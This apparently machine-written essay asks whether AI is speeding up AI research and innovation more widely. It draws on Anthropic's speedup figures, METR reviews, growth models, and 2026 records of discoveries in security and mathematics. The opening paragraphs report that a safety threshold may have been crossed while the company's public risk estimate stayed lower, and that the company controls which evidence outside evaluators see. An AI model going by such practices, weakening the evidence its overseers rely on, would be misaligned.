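Anthropic published the figures on code days after it filed for its stock market listing, and it went public in November. Investors may pay more for a company whose product seems to be building its own successor. But Anthropic also has a reason to report a smaller speedup. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Crossing it would invite pressure to slow down. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

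If the pressure had any effect in August, it seems to have kept the public estimate down. Anthropic's public risk report put the gain at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version said it was plausible that the gain was more than twofold, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic's power to decide which evidence readers could see is a bigger problem for METR's conclusions than the companies' interests are.

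### A single step or a compounding gain

A one-time change can also speed up AI progress. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused the acceleration. In the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that it came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later, and observers have mistaken it for the effect of AI on research.

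This would explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, and it fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's view that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, though the reasons for that view are redacted. Anthropic had also released a reasoning model in February 2025, so the delay would have to be in how heavily it used the method.

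Another possible explanation is model size. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview is a larger class of model than its predecessors, and that progress may slow again once compute returns to its trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic released later, scored only about 1 point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. METR argues that a jump alone doesn't explain the results, because later unreleased models stayed on the steeper line. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum commentator dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and it fitted quite well. On that reading, the acceleration is real but smaller, and there has been less time to observe it.

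Even if AI did cause a doubling, another might not follow, because making coding instant can at most double the speed of work that was half coding. The gain compounds only if AI also takes over choosing experiments and interpreting results, where METR's tests found it weakest. Cotra's third step supports the opposite conclusion, because progress could not stay at double speed for long unless AI's contribution kept growing.

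The explanations imply different slopes for Anthropic's index in the year to October 2027. If the cause was a larger model or a backlog of research, the slope should fall back towards its old level of about 15 points a year. If it was a single, lasting gain, the slope would stay near the recent 29. If the gain compounds, the slope should steepen again, and on Cotra's simplest extrapolation AI would reach superintelligence within that year. Scores for unreleased models would show the difference months before any public launch, but Anthropic currently decides whether anyone outside the company sees them.

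## From faster AI research to faster innovation everywhere

Faster AI research does not by itself produce new medicines or cheaper energy, though some forecasters expect these to follow quickly. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects that once models automate AI research, the automated engineers will go on "solving all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything". Many economists are more doubtful, because people may still have to do some of the work, and a slow task can hold up everything that depends on it.

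### A century in a decade

The most detailed argument for rapid progress across all of science and technology is Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. They ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived within ten years. Astronauts would have walked on the moon by mid-1929, and the Manhattan Project would have taken three months to reach Hiroshima. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably cause an acceleration of this size:

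1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. At some point, AI systems will contribute as much research effort as people do. Suppose that developers can no longer enlarge their training runs by then, but software still becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year and the computing power for running it doubles. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.
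3. From an idea production function, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise at least 600-fold.
4. Research also needs experiments and equipment. To allow for this, they round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and multiply it by ten. The projected rise is still a thousand times larger than the result.

The estimate of the required effort holds up well. In Jones's equation, it doesn't depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find, because fitting a century of progress into a decade means finding the same ideas, which takes the same amount of useful research. A century of human effort growing at 4% a year adds up to about 1,260 years of work at today's level. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, fitting this into ten years of steady growth takes an 850-fold rise in effort. If λ is 0.5, so that doubling the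 pace takes four times as many researchers, the decade takes a 25,000-fold rise. Both increases are far below ten million-fold.

The allowance for experiments is much weaker because it assumes that ten times as much thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. If thinking and experiments are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.71 for example, even unlimited thinking would make research at most 5.7 times as fast, but achieving a century of progress in a decade requires it to be ten times as fast.

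MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI systems could learn much more from each experiment. If experiments were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best ones and analysing the results. AI systems could also re-use old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and direct people, and later robots, in running more of them. Overall progress is also an average across fields, so a century's worth could arrive without any advance in medicine or particle physics if mathematics, computer science and computational biology moved fast enough.

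That is true if we measure progress by counting discoveries. But a hundred years of progress in mathematics can't replace a clinical trial, and the effect on people's lives depends on how far fast-moving fields can make up for slow ones.

### Slow tasks and weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined this problem in 2017. According to the summary of their work in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI could in principle replace people in producing ideas and lead to a singularity, but the sectors that are hard to improve would still limit growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that a Beethoven string quartet still takes as many players and as much time to perform as when it was written.

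Suppose half of a country's workers make goods and half care for the sick, and people want the two in fixed proportions. If factories become 100 times as productive, nearly everyone can move into care, and the country then has about twice as much of both. Further gains in factory productivity can add little, because almost all the workers are already carers.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks weak links, and calculate how much the economy would gain if machines did some of its tasks with infinite productivity. If those tasks now account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of:

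(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and Jones and Tonetti's preferred value is 0.3. Their calculation leaves everything else unchanged, so the people and machines that used to do those tasks produce nothing else. If those people and machines moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the exponent would be 1 ÷ (1 − σ). The table gives both results for software, which accounts for about 2% of US output, and for a more speculative case in which AI takes over thinking work that accounts for a third of output.

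| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ | Rise in output if nothing else changes | Rise if freed workers and machines move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Software | 0.5 | 2% | 4.1% |
| A third of the economy | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| A third of the economy | 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| A third of the economy | 0.75 | 238% | 406% |

The gain from unlimited software is small in every row. The gain from unlimited thinking work could be large, especially if people found other useful things to do, but it would still be a one-time increase rather than continuing growth.

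To get continuing growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They fitted the model to US data since 1950 and found that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

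Jones and Tonetti project growth in income per person under two assumptions. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, in which machines get better at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which widens the gap to 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. If 3% of tasks always need people, however, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which they assume is 0.5% a year.

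These dates depend on uncertain inputs. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines took over each year, a measurement they describe as heroic. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the historical gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The computer-industry scenario also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the rate the model matches to recent history. If growth has not yet reached that pace, the scenario's explosion would come later.

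The paper is still a draft, and its numbers may change. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger thinks even this is too slow and expects at least 30% by then, because AI will take over tasks sooner than the model allows. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Jones writes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, for example, but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

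### Feedback between software, chips and the economy

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a much more dramatic result by tracing how progress in one sector helps the others. AI workers can improve software, design better chips and produce goods, and the sale of those goods pays for more chips. Each gain leads to more AI workers. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a later column by the same four economists, estimates that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector.

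A simplified calculation shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose AI does 13% of all tasks, and the number of AI workers rises by 1%. The table shows the effect of that increase around each loop, using an r of 5 for chip research, as in the historical record, and a round figure of 1.5 for software.

| Loop | Calculation | Further increase in AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 13% × 5 | 0.65% |
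| Better software | 13% × 1.5 | 0.20% |
| More output, which pays for more chips | 13% × 1 | 0.13% |
| Total | | 0.98% |

The first 1% leads to almost another 1%, so the process nearly sustains itself. No single loop comes close to that. Chips contribute most because past research on them has been so productive. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also gives the hardware loops better odds of sustaining acceleration, with about 50% for the software loop alone, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

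But the r of 5 partly reflects spending on equipment. If adding researchers alone gave an r of 2.5, the threshold in this calculation would rise from 13% to 20%. Because new chips take time to arrive, a self-sustaining loop could also be slow. Davidson and colleagues accept that growth just above the threshold might take many decades to become dramatic. In another of their simulations, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, and a singularity follows within six years.

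The bigger problem is that the 13% threshold assumes a σ of 1, which removes the weak links. With a lower σ, AI's contribution shrinks as AI labour becomes plentiful. For example, if AI does tasks that account for 20% of costs and the amount of that work rises tenfold, a σ of 0.5 limits the growth in total output to 22% and reduces those tasks' share of costs to 2.4%. Another tenfold increase would add almost nothing. For growth to keep accelerating, AI has to take over new tasks fast enough to make up for the shrinking value of the old ones.

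Davidson and colleagues show that an explosion can happen if AI takes over tasks fast enough, and Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry scenario also ends in one. The two groups therefore differ mainly over how fast machines will replace people across the economy. AI has taken over research work at Anthropic remarkably fast, but AI research happens on computers, and much of the work in the economy doesn't. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automating research alone might not have the same effect.

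### Where discovery has sped up

If AI were already speeding up innovation in general, records of discoveries should show it. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, collects as many such records as its researchers could find and looks for a change of pace around the start of 2026. The clearest change is in computer security:

| Security flaws disclosed in | All of 2025 | 2026 so far |
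|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL, encryption software | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

AI accounts for much of the increase in reported flaws in cURL and OpenSSL, where many of the reports credit an AI system or a company that uses one. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's reports do, though people may have used AI without mentioning it. The increase is smaller for severe flaws. The number of flaws disclosed rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10%. That may be because attacks often come months after disclosure, or because many of the extra flaws matter little.

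In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but considered it hard to measure. The monthly number of papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. AI had helped solve three of the problems on five well-known lists.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. One of the 32 results was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so AI was not just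 disproving false conjectures.

OpenAI's results on open maths problems also cost little. On 6 October it published results on 372 problems, after trying about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The average result took about three hours of the computing power behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription. They estimate, very roughly, that this cost $100 to $1,000 per result. Even at $1,000 per problem, trying all 4,000 would have cost about $4 million if failures cost as much as successes.

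Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for faster progress through AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted in 2025 that progress would speed up most in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, and least in those that need slow or expensive experiments. Mathematicians don't need a laboratory. An AI system can also make thousands of attempts at a formal proof, and learn from them, without a person judging each one, because a computer can check them.

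The need for a laboratory can't be the whole explanation, however, because work on algorithms doesn't require one, and METR still found no clear acceleration across seven measures of software performance. The chess program Stockfish has kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, for example, and the 2025 version of Gurobi, a leading program for planning and scheduling problems, was only 0.6% faster than the one before. AI contributed to records in two of the seven measures, but the gains were not large by historical standards.

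METR suggests several reasons for the difference. Companies may have spent far more on finding security flaws, and Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret. Finally, programs like Stockfish may be hard to improve because experts have tuned them for years, whereas an unsolved problem in mathematics may have received much less attention.

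An algorithm can also be a major theoretical discovery without making any program faster. In October OpenAI published a method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, that needs slightly fewer steps than experts had thought possible. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) doesn't expect anyone to use it soon and knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. But he has no doubt that some of the ideas would become useful if mathematicians understood them. People will have to spend time on that, unless they leave that task to AI too.

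Outside mathematics and security, signs of acceleration are faint. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked for them in a large collection of preprints and found that the number of papers had grown fastest in AI itself. The papers did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than before. Authors appeared on more papers, mostly because teams had grown. Brand's data end in June, before most of the mathematical results, and would miss any laboratory work not yet published.

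### More hypotheses than experiments

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they spent most of that time on more research. Someone who used to work 45 hours a week and can now do the same work in 38 has time to do about 18% more. That is a useful gain, but far less than the tenfold speed-up needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

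The survey also shows extra work ending up in scientists' backlogs of untested hypotheses. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports for *Scientific American* that AI isn't helping as much in the laboratory. Scientists' use of ChatGPT is consistent with this. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use.

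Proposing more hypotheses than a laboratory can test is still useful if AI can identify the most promising ones. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and one in ten is right. If AI helps its scientists propose 20 a month, the laboratory still makes one discovery a month, and ten hypotheses join the queue. But if AI can also pick out the more promising half, and that half contains all the correct hypotheses, the laboratory makes two discoveries with the same ten tests. If AI helped the scientists propose 100 hypotheses a month and picked out the ten correct ones, the laboratory would make ten discoveries. After that, it could make more only by running experiments faster or running more of them at once.

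This is a simple case of MacAskill and Moorhouse's reply about getting more out of each experiment. It works best where predictions are reliable, as with Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. It works less well where nobody can predict much from existing data. The economics blog Noahpinion discusses the view that intelligence has diminishing returns, partly because small errors in measuring a complicated system soon ruin any forecast of its behaviour, so even a more intelligent forecaster would need better measurements.

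### How long new tools take to spread

A discovery raises incomes only once people use it, and in the past adoption has often been slow. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. Yet electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half, according to the economic historian Paul David in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

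In factories of the time, one large steam engine turned a long shaft, which drove the machines through belts. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed little else. The greater benefit came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build on a single storey and switch off whatever they weren't using. But this meant redesigning the factory, and the old buildings still worked. When productivity growth in American manufacturing finally jumped in the 1920s, David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of these motors.

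AI is spreading faster than motors did. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). But use is often shallow. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies report any effect on operating profit, no more than the year before. Noahpinion describes recent US productivity growth as decent but not amazing.

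These figures resemble those for the early electric motor, and many firms are likewise adding AI to old ways of working. They can't show how large the eventual gain will be, since the productivity figures for 1900 were little guide to the gains of the 1920s.

Whether growth becomes explosive could depend on how fast AI spreads. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) describes scenarios where full automation eventually makes the world economy 100 times as large. If the rise takes ten years, growth averages 58% a year, but if it takes a century, growth averages under 5%. For growth to average 30%, the rise must take no more than about 18 years. The review lists slow automation among the more compelling objections to explosive growth, but argues that it is unlikely to prevent it, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, with an elasticity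 of substitution (σ) of 0.3, infinite productivity in 95% of the economy multiplies output by only 3.6. Most of a hundredfold rise would therefore have to come from automating the final 5%, perhaps quite suddenly.

### Learning from use

Slow adoption might delay progress in AI itself as well as its benefits. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that a data centre full of automated AI researchers could not produce a system superhuman at everything, because nobody gets good at most things without practice. AI companies have plenty of text about running a firm or negotiating a treaty, but very few records of people doing these things step by step. Programming is an exception, since the text of a program is the work itself.

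Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. Simulations might supply some, but Reed doubts that the automated researchers could tell whether AI was learning the right lesson from them. Even in programming, the people who maintain the software would have rejected nearly half of the solutions that AI graders accepted on one popular test. In business, some of the necessary information doesn't exist until customers choose between real products. AI would therefore have to learn from wide real-world use, which takes time and other people's cooperation.

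The results of 2026 support Reed so far, since the fastest progress has come where a computer can check the answer. But the argument is weaker against AI systems that learn on the job. Reed replies that automated researchers could not design a good method for such learning without a varied set of real problems to test it on. They would already have some, though, because millions of people bring their problems to these systems, and some companies may share the outcomes. Copies can also share what they learn. If a thousand copies each spent a year in a different factory, the developer could train the next model on a thousand years of experience, whereas most of what a human apprentice learns stays with that apprentice. Using more copies would not shorten the wait for results that take a year to appear.

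Digital workers could also adopt new tools far more quickly than people. If each of 10,000 employees needs 20 hours of training on a new system, a company loses 200,000 hours of work, and some employees will keep using the old system anyway. With digital workers, the developer updates the model once and every copy can use the system the same day. A new company staffed mostly by digital workers would have no old habits to change and could take customers from firms that were slow to reorganise.

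Noahpinion adds that AI could spread know-how that firms have never managed to write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No single employee could explain how, because the skill consists of many small tricks that different people know. Rivals may take decades to develop their own. With cameras and sensors throughout a plant, AI might notice which small changes improve the product, suggest others to try, and help a lagging firm catch up within a few years. People working with AI would share in this progress too.

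This would remove some causes of delay but leave others. In 1900, digital engineers could have designed a better factory layout within days, but the owner would still have had to pay for a new building while the old one was making money. A hospital can't use a new drug until patients have taken it long enough to show whether it is safe, however quickly its digital staff can read the results.
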